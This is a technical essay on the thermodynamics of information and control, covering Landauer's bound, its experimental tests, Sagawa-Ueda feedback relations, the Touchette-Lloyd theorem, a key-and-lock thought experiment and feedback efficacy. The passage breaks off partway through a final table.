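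Rolf Landauer's argument, as de Oliveira Junior and colleagues retell it, is that resetting a particle to the left of two wells takes energy when you don't know where it starts. If you know that it is on the left, you do nothing. If you know that it is on the right, you push it over the barrier and slow it down on the other side, recovering the energy you used. Neither reset takes any net energy, but the two procedures are different. No single frictionless schedule of forces could bring the particle to rest on the left from either side. Played backward, the schedule would have to send a particle that starts on the left to both wells, but in mechanics each starting state has only one future. A reset that works without knowing the state therefore has to leave a trace somewhere else, normally as heat.

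The modern proof is more general and rests on three assumptions. The surroundings start in thermal equilibrium, they start uncorrelated with the memory, and the whole process is reversible at the microscopic level, with nothing outside the account taking part. Then

heat/k_BT = entropy lost by the memory + correlation left between memory and surroundings + disturbance of the surroundings.

Mutual information measures the correlation, and relative entropy measures the disturbance. Neither can be negative, so the heat in units of k_BT is at least the entropy that the memory loses. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues attribute reported violations of this bound to initial correlations between the memory and its surroundings.

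Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for calculation itself. Charles Bennett showed that a computer can record each step it takes, copy the answer to a separate tape, and then run backward to clear the record, leaving only the input and the answer. In principle, a chess program could examine a billion positions this way with no minimum energy per position, so the least energy a search requires doesn't indicate how long or clever the search was. Real computers are far from this limit. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) reports that the lowest energy for switching one element was about 1,000 k_BT at the time.

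That paper also contains one of the cleanest tests of the principle. In 2012, researchers had already reset a memory made from a glass bead two micrometres across, held in two wells created by a laser jumping between two spots. But the bead sometimes ended up in the wrong well, so they had to correct their figures to estimate the value for a complete reset. Jun and colleagues avoided this by using wells defined in software. A camera photographed a 200-nanometre fluorescent particle in water every 10 milliseconds, a computer calculated the force a double well would exert at that position, and electrodes applied it. The barrier between the wells was 13 k_BT high, enough to stop the particle from crossing by chance.

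Each reset had four stages:

1. Lower the barrier, so that the particle can wander between the two sides.
2. Tilt the landscape towards the right-hand well.
3. Raise the barrier again.
4. Remove the tilt.

The heat involved is far too small to measure with a thermometer, so the researchers calculated the work from the particle's path, adding up how much the energy at its position changed each time they altered the landscape. The average work fell as the cycles got longer, and extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles gave 0.71 ± 0.03 k_BT, compared with the theoretical value of 0.69 k_BT.

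They then ran the same sequence without the tilt. The particle ended up on either side at random, so there was no reset. The extrapolated work was 0.05 ± 0.03 k_BT. This comparison is the best part of the experiment because it ties the work to reducing two possible states to one, since raising and lowering a barrier takes almost no work by itself. Some individual resets took less than k_BT ln 2, which the principle allows because it limits only the average.

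Faster resets take more work. The fitted average is (0.71 + 1.39/τ) k_BT for a cycle of length τ, measured in units of about 15 seconds, the time the particle takes to diffuse from one well to the other. A 15-second reset therefore takes about 2.1 k_BT, three times the minimum. *Optimizing optimal transport* (Tojo, Nagase and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for systems dominated by friction, and shows how to choose the final distribution that requires the least work while still accomplishing a given task. A process of duration τ takes at least k_BT L²/(Dτ) of work beyond the free energy change, where D is the diffusion coefficient and L measures how far the probability has to travel. Moving a particle like Jun's by 5 micrometres in one second takes at least 15 k_BT of this extra work. If two targets have the same equilibrium probability, they are worth the same number of bits, but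 the farther one takes more work to reach in a given time.

The rule changes when friction is weak. In *Work as a function of protocol duration*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a memory made from a tiny springboard that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air. The work for slow resets was within 1 per cent of Landauer's value. For fast resets, they trained a neural network on a simulation to find sequences that took little work, then ran them on the device. In a reset that lasts one vibration, the learned sequence needs about a quarter of the work of a simple one. But a very fast reset leaves no time for heat to escape, so squeezing the system into half its space doubles its temperature. That takes k_BT of work instead of k_BT ln 2, not counting friction.

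### Measuring and erasing

Szilard attributed the demon's unavoidable energy use to measurement, while Bennett attributed it to erasing the record. In *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, Sagawa and Ueda (2008) showed that the division of energy between measurement and erasure depends on how the memory is built, and only the total has a fixed minimum.

Let H be the entropy of the recorded results and I the mutual information between the record and the measured system, both in nats. Let ΔF be the average rise in the memory's free energy when it goes from its blank state to holding a result. Then

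W_measure ≥ ΔF − k_BT(H − I)

W_erase ≥ k_BT H − ΔF

W_measure + W_erase ≥ k_BT I.

The memory's free energy and the record's entropy H both cancel in the sum. A sensor that is wrong one time in ten still produces a record with a full bit of entropy, but only 0.53 bits of it are information about the system. The minimum total work is therefore 0.37 k_BT, rather than the 0.69 k_BT required for a full bit of information.

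Sagawa and Ueda give an example of a memory that takes zero work, on average, to erase. It is a box containing a single molecule, with a partition that leaves four fifths of the volume on the left and one fifth on the right. The molecule represents "0" if it is on the left and "1" if it is on the right. Suppose both are equally likely. To erase the record, you first slide the partition slowly to the middle. If the molecule is on the left, this compresses it and takes 0.47 k_BT of work. If it is on the right, it expands and you get back 0.92 k_BT. On average you gain 0.22 k_BT. You then remove the partition, which takes no work, and compress the molecule into the left four fifths of the box. This resets the memory to "0" and takes 0.22 k_BT, the same amount you gained on average in the first step.

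The work is now done during the measurement. The memory starts at "0", so recording a "0" takes no work. To record a "1", you let the molecule expand into the whole box, which yields 0.22 k_BT of work, and then squeeze it into the small compartment, which takes 1.61 k_BT. Recording a "1" therefore takes a net 1.39 k_BT. This happens half the time, so the average is 0.69 k_BT, which is k_BT ln 2 again. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with unequal wells in which erasure did take less than k_BT ln 2.

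A demon can gain at most k_BT I of work from its information. Measurement and erasure together require at least that much work, and this minimum is exactly enough to preserve the second law.

### Three ways to pay for lower entropy

Daniel C divides the world into an agent, the subsystem it steers and the surroundings, and finds three ways for the agent to lower the subsystem's entropy without lowering total entropy. The agent can release heat into the surroundings, move the entropy into its own memory, or use information it already has about the subsystem.

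A switch and a one-bit memory are enough to show all three. The switch starts up or down with equal probability, and the goal is to make sure it ends up down.

If the agent forces the switch down without checking its position, the switch loses one bit of entropy and the surroundings gain at least one bit, which means at least k_BT ln 2 of heat. The agent can instead swap the contents of a blank memory with the switch. The switch is then down, and the memory holds the switch's old position. This swap is reversible, so it need not release any heat. If the agent already has a correct record of the switch's position, it can flip the switch whenever the record is "up". The switch ends down, and the memory is no more random than before.

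| Entropy in bits | Switch | Memory | Shared by switch and memory | Surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release heat | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | rises by at least 1 |
| Fill the memory | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | no change |
| Use an existing record | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | no change |

The joint entropy of the switch and memory is the sum of their separate entropies minus the information they share. In the last row, it is one bit both before and after the agent acts. The agent uses up the correlation between them. Once every switch in a building is down, an old list of which ones were up contains no information about their current positions, but it still takes up a page.

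The total can't fall because the laws of motion never take two different microscopic states to the same one. Suppose Maxwell's demon has let molecules through its door until they are all on the right. The gas looks the same whether a given molecule started there or the demon let it in from the left. The difference between these histories must still exist somewhere, and here it is in the demon's memory.

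Blank memory therefore gets used up, like fuel. An empty gigabyte can absorb 8 × 10⁹ bits of entropy. At 300 K that corresponds to 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of work, less than a millionth of the work of lifting the paper clip. A useful record is also a resource, but it must have come from an earlier measurement or a common cause, so the energy a given act of steering takes depends partly on when you start counting. An agent that starts with blank memory and a useful record may release no heat until it has to clear the memory or update the record.

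### Where the controller ends

A reset can also appear to break Landauer's limit if the controller's memory is left out of the account. Dago and Bellon (2026) deliberately produced this effect in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*. The memory they reset was another vibrating springboard. A feedback circuit gave it two wells by moving its resting position to whichever side the springboard was on. Normally the circuit switches sides when the springboard passes the midpoint, but Dago and Bellon made it wait until the springboard had gone a little farther.

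Each late switch takes some energy out of the springboard, so during the reset it behaves as if it were colder than the surrounding air. With late switching, a slow reset took an average of 0.54 k_BT of work, or 78 per cent of Landauer's minimum. Switching early had the opposite effect and raised the work to about 0.9 k_BT.

The explanation is that the circuit has to store which side the springboard came from. This is information about the system, and the measured work doesn't include the energy needed to erase it. Dago and Bellon consider a very long delay. The springboard would never leave its original well during the first half of the procedure, and the measured work would be zero. The circuit's record would then hold the whole bit, and erasing it would take the full k_BT ln 2.

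*Energetic cost of feedback control* (Ehrich, Still and Sivak, 2022) includes the controller in its energy accounting from the beginning. It models a particle in a spring-like trap. At regular intervals, the controller moves the centre of the trap to the particle's measured position, which lowers the particle's potential energy. The particle then drifts away from the centre, taking in heat from the surroundings. If you look only at the particle, the controller is extracting work from heat.

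In their model the controller is itself a physical object, coupled to the particle by forces. An outside experimenter changes those forces on a fixed timetable, without knowing where the particle is. Ehrich and colleagues split the total work into the "apparent" work, which is what you would calculate if the trap were just a knob that someone turned, and the additional work of moving the controller to its new position. In one of their cases, the variance of the measurement error is a tenth of the particle's natural variance in the trap, and the interval between measurements is 0.3 of the time the particle takes to settle. Their formulas then give these averages for each correction:

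- work extracted from the particle: 0.20 k_BT
- least additional work to run the controller: 0.81 k_BT
- least net cost: 0.61 k_BT.

The device produces net energy only if you leave out the energy its controller uses. More accurate and more frequent measurements extract energy faster, but they increase the controller's energy use by more. With the controller counted, the net energy use is zero only if the measurements are so poor that the feedback achieves nothing.

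Many studies leave out the controller, which is reasonable if the question is about the particle. Jun and colleagues excluded their camera, computer and laser. *Harnessing higher-dimensional fluctuations in an information engine* (2025) sets out to maximize an engine's performance without accounting for nearly continuous measurement, and notes that a full tally of entropy production would have to include it.

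The omitted part can be much larger than the part that remains. *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock* (Wadhia, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes a clock that ticks when a single electric charge passes through two tiny traps, called quantum dots, at 0.18 K. A nearby sensor detects each passage. The ticking produced about 60 k_B of entropy per tick, while reading the ticks produced between 10⁹ and 10¹¹ k_B, depending on the method.

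With no voltage across the dots, charges are equally likely to move forward and backward, so on average the ticking mechanism produces no entropy and the net count is zero. An observer can still tell the time by recording every jump in either direction. But the sensor that detects the jumps needs power, which someone who measured only the dots would miss. When Wadhia and colleagues reduced that power too far, the clock stopped working.

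None of these boundaries is correct in general. For the thermostat with the 2-kilowatt heater, the account might cover only measuring and erasing a one-bit reading (at least k_BT ln 2), include the heater as well (2,000 joules a second), or extend to the fuel burned at a power station that is 40 per cent efficient (5,000 joules a second). The room is equally warm in all three accounts, so the thermostat's optimization power relative to an unheated room is the same.

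## How much control an observation can add

Measuring a system and later erasing the record takes at least k_BT of work per nat of information gathered. The measurement lets a controller choose an action that suits the system's state. Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could remove without measuring.

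### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which fixes the action. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy removed. On the right, I(X;C) is the information gathered, and ΔH_open is the most entropy that any available action can remove without a measurement, from any starting distribution. ΔH_open is large when an action such as braking is available, and negative if every action makes the state less predictable. It only needs to cover single actions, because choosing between actions at random never removes more entropy than the best single action.

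The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's later paper has four steps.

1. Look only at the occasions when the controller ends up in a particular state c. On those occasions the system starts with the distribution p(x|c), and the controller always does the same thing. A blind controller facing a system with that starting distribution would be in the same position. So the entropy falls by at most ΔH_open, which means that H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.
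2. Average over all the controller's states. This gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
3. Someone who can't see the controller's state is on average at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who can, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
4. Subtract both sides from H(X). Since H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C), the result is the theorem.

None of these steps uses any physics, so the theorem applies to a bit in a computer program as well as to a gas.

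### Using information well and badly

In Touchette and Lloyd's one-bit example, both actions (leaving the bit alone and flipping it) only relabel the states, so ΔH_open is zero and the controller can remove at most as much entropy as it gathers in information. Acting without observing the bit can even increase its entropy. If the bit starts at 0 with probability 0.9, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and using a fair coin toss to decide whether to flip it raises that to one bit.

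If the state is a random bit, a controller with a perfect sensor reaches this limit by removing the full bit of entropy. A controller whose sensor is wrong one time in ten also reaches it. The sensor's reading carries 0.53 bits of information. The state ends at 1 one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller removes 0.53 bits.

A controller can also gather information without reducing uncertainty about the bit. Suppose the bit starts at 0 nine times in ten and the sensor is still wrong one time in ten. Its readings now carry 0.21 bits of information about the state. When the sensor reads 0, the state is almost certainly 0, and the controller leaves it alone. When it reads 1, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because false alarms are as common as correct ones, so flipping the bit doesn't help. The bit ends at 0 nine times in ten, as it began. The 0.21 bits remain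 as a correlation between the controller's record and the bit, and this correlation is the slack in step 3 of the proof. Touchette and Lloyd don't count this as control, since the bit is no more predictable to anyone who can't read the record.

Overreacting wastes information too. Suppose a particle's position has a bell-shaped distribution around a target, and the sensor's error has the same spread. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the position. If the controller moves the particle back by the whole measured distance, the sensor's error replaces the original spread, so the controller removes no entropy. If it moves the particle back by half that distance, the variance halves and the controller removes the full half bit.

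If a controller measures repeatedly, only new information can add control. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, give the entropy reduction at each step as the mutual information between the system and the current action, given all the earlier actions. Reading a stationary switch twice with a perfect sensor therefore yields only one bit in total.

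In a chaotic system, a controller needs information just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), in which small differences between starting positions grow from step to step. At r = 3.7825, a small interval of possible positions stretches about 1.5-fold per step on average, which adds 0.59 bits of uncertainty, so ΔH_open is −0.59. A controller that keeps x near an unstable fixed point by adjusting r slightly after each reading has to gather at least 0.59 bits per step. It also can't confine x to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the sensor's precision. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to this limit but did not pass it.

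### A lock with a 50-bit key

In one thought experiment, a register of a million random bits is behind a lock whose key is 50 random bits. An agent sends a guess at the key together with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message overwrites the register. Otherwise nothing happens.

An agent that has read the 50-bit key can set the whole register to zeros, which removes a million bits of entropy, 20,000 times as many bits as the agent observed. An agent that hasn't read the key guesses it correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so on average it removes 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, about a billionth of a bit. Reading 50 bits therefore seems to add about a million bits of control.

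Whether this contradicts the theorem depends on which starting distribution you use for ΔH_open:

| Starting distribution for ΔH_open | ΔH_open (bits) | Information (bits) | Supposed limit (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actual one, with the key unknown | 0.000000001 | 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| The most favourable one, with the key known | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,050 | 1,000,000 |

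The theorem uses the second row. In some possible starting distributions, the key is certain to be one particular string and the register is random. An agent that always sends that string clears the register without observing anything, so ΔH_open is a million bits and the theorem holds.

Step 1 of the proof shows why the maximum has to include these cases. Once the controller has read the key, the original distribution no longer describes the system it is acting on, because the key is now known. Touchette and Lloyd warn in their later paper that the original distribution alone is not enough to calculate ΔH_open. Their first paper defined it only as "the maximum entropy decrease that can be obtained by open-loop control", without specifying the starting distribution. In *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, Bania (2019) quotes the inequality with the open-loop entropy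 calculated from the actual starting distribution, and the lock violates that version.

The correct version is less useful for the lock. If an agent clears the register, the theorem implies only that it had at least 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 0 bits of information, even though without the key it would have had about one chance in 10¹⁵ of succeeding. The theorem is much more informative about the leave-or-flip controller, which must have gathered a full bit of information if a random bit always ends at 0.

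### What the information does limit

A version of "one bit per bit" holds for the lock if we measure the probability of success instead of the entropy removed. Suppose an agent makes an n-bit observation and then achieves some goal with probability r. An agent that can't make the observation can guess it, picking each of the 2ⁿ possibilities with equal probability, and act on the guess. The guess is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so this agent succeeds with probability at least r/2ⁿ. An n-bit observation can therefore make success at most 2ⁿ times as likely as it would be under the best strategy without it.

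On the logarithmic scale of optimization power, that is a gain of at most n bits. The lock reaches this limit, since reading the 50-bit key raises the chance of success from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1. The leave-or-flip controller also reaches it, since observing one bit raises its chance of success from ½ to 1. The limit doesn't depend on what happens after a success, so the same 50 bits could unlock a register of a trillion bits.

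The post *Do-Divergence* proves a related theorem for mutual information. It compares the real agent with a blind one that takes each action as often as the real agent does, but ignores its observations. The relative entropy between the real agent's outcomes and the blind agent's is at most the mutual information between the real agent's actions and observations. By definition, this mutual information is the relative entropy between the real pairs of actions and observations and pairs in which the two are independent, as they are for the blind agent. The same process turns both kinds of pairs into outcomes, and processing can't increase relative entropy.

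For the lock, the blind agent sends random keys and a message of zeros. It clears the register with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, while the agent with the key always clears it. The relative entropy is 50 bits, equal to the information used. More generally, guaranteeing a target with baseline probability q takes a relative entropy of at least log₂(1/q) bits. So an agent that always hits its target can't have more bits of optimization power, relative to this baseline, than it has bits of information linking its actions to its observations. (An agent that hits it once may simply have been lucky.)

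*Do-Divergence* applies the same result to Maxwell's demon. If the demon opened and closed its door without looking, the molecules would end up on both sides. Gathering all n of them on the right is about n bits away from that outcome, so the demon's actions must share at least n bits of information with its observations. Landauer's principle leads to a similar conclusion, but many derivations of the principle assume the second law, whereas this argument uses only probabilities.

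The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a thermostat has its heater on 40 per cent of the time. The baseline is then a heater that is on equally often, but at random, which would already keep the room fairly warm. Only the thermostat's timing counts as control. If the baseline is an unheated room, the heat counts as well. The difference is much greater for the lock. Relative to an agent that does nothing, a register full of zeros counts as a million bits of optimization power, because a random register has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of containing all zeros.

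### Amplifiers

The lock is an amplifier, a mechanism that turns a small input into a large effect. A bank password and a safe's combination work the same way, as does the thermostat's switch, which uses a one-bit reading to control 2,000 joules a second. If the world contains amplifiers, the information an agent uses sets no general limit on the size of its effects. The limit depends on the mechanisms the agent has access to, which someone else may have built.

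Some amplifiers offer more choice than others. A button that opens or closes a hundred doors at once has a large effect, but whoever presses it can choose between only two arrangements of the doors. The lock lets an agent put any of 2^1,000,000 strings in the register, but to choose one, the agent has to send a million-bit message. The 50 observed bits give the agent access to the register. The contents are determined by the message, which the agent didn't have to learn from the system.

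A version of the lock made from reversible parts shows where the register's entropy goes. In the original version, the message overwrites the register's old contents and destroys them, which the microscopic laws of physics don't allow. The reversible version is set in a world that is one long tape of bits, where every change can be run backward. One suitable part is the Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1 and otherwise does nothing.

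The simplest lock of this kind has a one-bit key and protects a one-bit register. It also needs two "fuel" bits, the first set to 0 and the second to 1. Three gates are enough:

1. Swap the two fuel bits if the key is 1.
2. Swap them again if the guess is 1.
3. Swap the message bit with the register bit if the second fuel bit is 1.

If the key and the guess match, the fuel bits swap twice or not at all, so the second is still 1 and the message goes into the register. If they differ, the fuel bits swap once and the register stays as it was. The fuel bits now record whether the guess was right. Anyone who doesn't know whether it was right can't reuse the bits, because they don't know what state the bits are in.

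The old contents of the register are now where the message used to be. Knowing the key lets the agent clear a million random bits this way, but the agent has to supply a million zeros and ends up with a million random bits in their place. This is the same exchange as swapping a switch with a blank memory. Resetting the resulting random bits at 300 K would take at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, 20,000 times the minimum for resetting a record of the 50-bit key.

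How much fuel the lock needs depends on the laws of this world. If there is a gate that swaps two bits whenever two others are equal, that gate can do the whole job in one step without fuel.

The agent also has to know what the gates do. On a tape of 4 million bits, specifying the position of one bit takes 22 bits. If a one-bit key protects a million-bit register, the lock needs a million of the four-bit gates, and listing them individually would take 88 million bits, far more than the agent can set. But the gates follow a pattern, and a rule that describes one gate and how it repeats along the register takes only about 108 bits. The laws of nature are similarly regular, so people can use a short list of them in a great many situations.

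Gates the agent doesn't know about will gradually scramble the bits it relies on. Suppose one gate in a hundred is unknown and changes one bit somewhere on the tape. After 400 million gates, the agent will have lost track of about 63 per cent of the bits it started with. The mutual information in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers only what the controller learns about the current state. It doesn't include knowledge of the rules, such as what the gates do, because the theorem takes the effect of each action as given.

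### Removing entropy and reaching a goal

A controller must remove entropy to reach any goal that is narrower than the system's starting uncertainty. Suppose it has to bring the system into one of M acceptable states every time. The final entropy can't exceed log₂ M, so if the system starts with entropy H, the controller must remove at least H − log₂ M bits. If a random bit has to end at 0, for example, the controller must remove the full bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

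Touchette and Lloyd's measure of efficiency does not capture whether a controller reaches its goal. Suppose the goal in their one-bit example is to set the bit to 0, but the sensor is always wrong. The sensor still supplies one bit of information, because anyone who knew about the fault could work out the true state from the reading. But a controller that acts as if the readings were correct will flip every 0 and leave every 1 alone, so the bit always ends at 1. The controller has removed one bit of entropy using one bit of information, which is perfect efficiency by their measure, even though it has failed every time.

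Some goals require adding entropy. Someone who shuffles a new pack of 52 cards wants to raise its entropy from zero to about 226 bits. Touchette and Lloyd mention controllers designed to mix or destabilize a system, where the goal would be to maximize the final entropy rather than minimize it.

The theorem would still be true with expected utility in place of entropy, but it would be useless. The open-loop term would again be a maximum over all starting distributions, including the one in which the system is certain to be in the state that offers the greatest possible improvement. No controller can gain more than that on average, however much information it has, so the information term is unnecessary.

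Bania avoids this by comparing feedback with the best open-loop strategy from the same starting point. The improvement from feedback is then at most some function of the information gathered. This function is zero at zero information and never decreases as information grows, but its shape depends on the system. For a particle with a bell-shaped distribution that the controller can move any distance, each bit can reduce the mean squared distance from the target by at most a factor of four. Cao and Feito describe a device that drives particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. Its gain in particle flow is at most proportional to the square root of the information per measurement.

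One measure of failure at the lock is the number of wrong bits in the register. An agent without the key leaves about 500,000 wrong on average. If it reads 40 bits of the key and guesses the other ten, it opens the lock one time in 1,024, which lowers the average by fewer than 500 bits. Reading the last ten bits as well removes the remaining 499,500 or so.

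## The second law with feedback, and a measure of how well information is used

How much a measurement improves a result depends on how the controller uses it. When the result is work, the improvement has a known limit, and a number called the feedback efficacy, γ, measures how well the controller used the information. Both follow from a version of the second law written as an equation.

### The second law as an equation

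Let W be the work that someone does on a small system that starts in equilibrium at temperature T. W is negative if the system delivers work. Let ΔF be the difference in equilibrium free energy between the final and initial settings of the forces. The ordinary second law is then

⟨W⟩ ≥ ΔF,

where the angle brackets mean an average over many runs. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski found an equation that holds however fast the forces change:

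⟨e^(−(W−ΔF)/k_BT)⟩ = 1.

Suppose a particle sits in a spring-like trap. Its position has a bell-shaped distribution around the centre, with a standard deviation called the thermal spread. Someone suddenly moves the trap to the right by two thermal spreads. The trap keeps its shape, so ΔF is zero. The work averages 2 k_BT, but in 16 per cent of runs it is negative because the particle was already more than halfway to the new centre. These runs have large values of e^(−W/k_BT), which bring the average of that quantity to exactly 1.

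The second law follows because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Ritort (2024) points out in *Nonequilibrium work relations for energy and information* that the equation is more informative than the inequality because it also covers the rare runs that go the "wrong" way. Denis Evans and collaborators observed such runs in 2002 by dragging a bead through water with a laser trap.

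*Hamiltonian Derivations of the Generalized Jarzynski Equalities under Feedback Control* (Sagawa, 2011) uses a short proof from mechanics, which treats everything that exchanges heat with the system as part of the system.

1. At equilibrium, a starting state with energy E₀ has probability e^(−E₀/k_BT)/Z₀, where Z₀ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. W is the final energy E₁ minus E₀. Multiplying the probability by e^(−W/k_BT) therefore gives e^(−E₁/k_BT)/Z₀.
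3. The laws of mechanics take different starting states to different final states and preserve the volume they occupy. Adding up over all starting states is therefore the same as adding up over all final states, which gives Z₁/Z₀.
4. Free energy is −k_BT ln Z, so Z₁/Z₀ equals e^(−ΔF/k_BT). Dividing by this gives Jarzynski's equation.

Step 3 fails under feedback, because a controller that treats two starting states differently can bring both to the same final state. In the ideal Szilard engine, W is −k_BT ln 2 in every run and ΔF is zero, so the average is 2 instead of 1.

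### Adding the information

Sagawa and Ueda (2009), in *Generalized Jarzynski Equality under Nonequilibrium Feedback Control*, restored the equation by including the information from the measurement. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the sensor reports y when the system is in state x, and P(y) the overall probability of that report. The information in a single run is

I = ln [P(y|x)/P(y)],

and its average is the mutual information. For a molecule that is equally likely to be on either side and a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, a correct report has I = ln 1.8 = 0.59 nats. A wrong one has I = ln 0.2 = −1.61 nats, because it makes the true state seem less likely. The average is 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits.

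The new equation is

⟨e^(−(W−ΔF)/k_BT − I)⟩ = 1.

The proof takes one report y at a time. The controller always responds to that report with the same sequence of forces, so the four steps above still apply. The only new factor is P(y|x), the chance of getting the report. Multiplying by e^(−I), which is P(y)/P(y|x), replaces this factor with P(y). Each report then contributes P(y) to the total, and these probabilities add up to 1.

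The second law with feedback follows in the same way as before:

⟨W⟩ ≥ ⟨ΔF⟩ − k_BT⟨I⟩.

The free energy change is now also an average because the final forces may depend on the report. Again, only new information counts when measurements are repeated.

A Szilard engine can reach this limit even with the unreliable sensor. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Feedback Control* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2011) describes a demon that stops the partition before it reaches the end of the box. With an error rate of one in ten, the best place to stop is where the reported side fills nine tenths of the box. If the report is right, the molecule's space expands from half the box to nine tenths, and the demon gains k_BT ln 1.8 of work. If the report is wrong, the demon squeezes the molecule into the last tenth, which takes k_BT ln 5 of work. The average gain is 0.37 k_BT, exactly k_BT times the information.

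Few controllers reach this limit. Ashida, Funo and colleagues (2014) note in *General achievable bound of extractable work under feedback control* that reaching it in general would require an unlimited number of adjustable parameters.

### Measuring feedback efficacy

The information in the limit depends only on the measurement. To describe what the controller does with it, Sagawa and Ueda return to Jarzynski's average and give its value under feedback a name:

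γ = ⟨e^(−(W−ΔF)/k_BT)⟩.

One way to find γ is to run the engine many times, record the work and calculate the average. The other way does not involve measuring work at all:

1. Choose one of the possible reports, and let the system reach equilibrium under the forces that the controller would finish with after that report.
2. Apply the controller's sequence of forces in reverse order, without feedback.
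3. Measure the system at the point in the reversed sequence that corresponds to the original measurement. Over many runs, find the fraction in which the sensor gives the chosen report. (If the sensor measures velocity, its sign has to be reversed.)
4. Do this for every possible report, and add up the fractions.

When e^(−I) is left out of the proof, P(y|x) stays in the sum. The sum for each report is then the probability of getting that report in a reversed run, assuming that the sensor makes the same errors whichever way the motion runs. Adding these probabilities over all reports gives γ.

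Without feedback, the controller applies the same forces after every report. The fractions then cover all the possible results of a single experiment, so they add up to 1. For the ideal Szilard engine, the reversed run for "left" starts with the partition at the right-hand end of the box and pushes it to the middle, which always leaves the molecule on the left. The reversed run for "right" always leaves it on the right, so γ = 1 + 1 = 2. In general, γ can't exceed the number of possible reports.

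The efficacy also limits the average gain, meaning the work saved compared with the free energy change:

⟨ΔF − W⟩ ≤ k_BT ln γ.

This follows from the definition of γ, again because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. If γ is less than 1, its logarithm is negative and the controller must waste work.

A two-state system is enough to show the difference between having information and using it well. In *Information engine with feedback delay based on a two level system* (2023), a particle jumps between a higher-energy state and a lower-energy one. If the controller finds the particle in the higher state, it swaps the energies of the two states and collects the difference. The efficacy is γ = 2(1 − p), where p is the equilibrium probability of the higher state.

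Suppose p is 0.1, which corresponds to an energy difference of 2.2 k_BT. Then γ is 1.8 and the controller gains 0.22 k_BT on average. If a wiring fault makes the controller swap the energies when the particle is in the lower state instead, each measurement still provides 0.47 bits, but γ falls to 0.2 and the controller must supply 1.98 k_BT on average.

### A higher efficacy can mean less work

Sagawa and Ueda interpret γ as a measure of how efficiently the controller uses information to reduce wasted work. If the wasted work and the information have a joint Gaussian distribution, ln γ is minus their covariance, so a large γ means the controller wastes less work in runs where it gains more information. In other cases γ can be misleading, because it is an exponential average, which gives heavy weight to the runs that waste the least work.

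The Szilard engine with the unreliable sensor is an example. If the demon stops the partition when the reported side fills a fraction v of the box, Sagawa and Ueda's formulas give γ = 1.8v + 0.2(1 − v). The information is 0.37 nats in every row:

| v | γ | Limit on average gain, ln γ (k_BT) | Actual average gain (k_BT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
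| 0.99 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 0.9999 | 1.80 | 0.59 | −0.23 |

Past v = 0.9, the demon gains a little more work when the report is right but loses much more when it is wrong. The runs with large losses hardly affect γ, since e^(−W/k_BT) is close to zero when W is large. So γ keeps rising even as the average gain falls and then becomes a loss, and an engine tuned to maximize γ would no longer be a source of work.

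### The information ratchet

Sagawa and Ueda also designed an "information ratchet", which moves a particle to the right by feedback alone. The particle is in a spring-like trap, and its position has variance S around the centre. The controller measures the position with a Gaussian error of variance N. If the reading is at least L to the right of the centre, the controller moves the trap to the right by 2L. Otherwise it leaves the trap where it is. Either way, it then waits for the particle to settle and measures again.

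The midpoint between the old and new centres is at L, so a particle beyond L is closer to the new centre. Moving the trap then lowers the particle's potential energy, and the controller extracts work. If the sensor is wrong and the particle is short of L, moving the trap takes work.

To find γ, add the probabilities for the two reversed procedures. If the trap stays at its original position, the reading has variance S + N around the centre, and γ includes the probability that it is below L. If the trap starts at 2L, γ includes the probability that the reading is above L. By symmetry these probabilities are equal, and their sum is

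γ = 1 + erf(L/√(2(S + N))),

where erf(t) is the error function, (2/√π) times the area under e^(−u²) between u = 0 and u = t. It rises from 0 at t = 0 towards 1 for large t. A larger measurement error therefore brings γ down towards 1.

The average work per measurement is

⟨W⟩/k_BT = (L²/S) erfc(L/√(2(S + N))) − [2L/√(2π(S + N))] e^(−L²/(2(S + N))),

with erfc(t) = 1 − erf(t). For L equal to one thermal spread, √S, these formulas give:

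| Error variance, N/S | Information (nats) | γ | ln γ | Average work extracted (k_BT) | Average move to the right (thermal spreads) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unlimited | 1.68 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.52 | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
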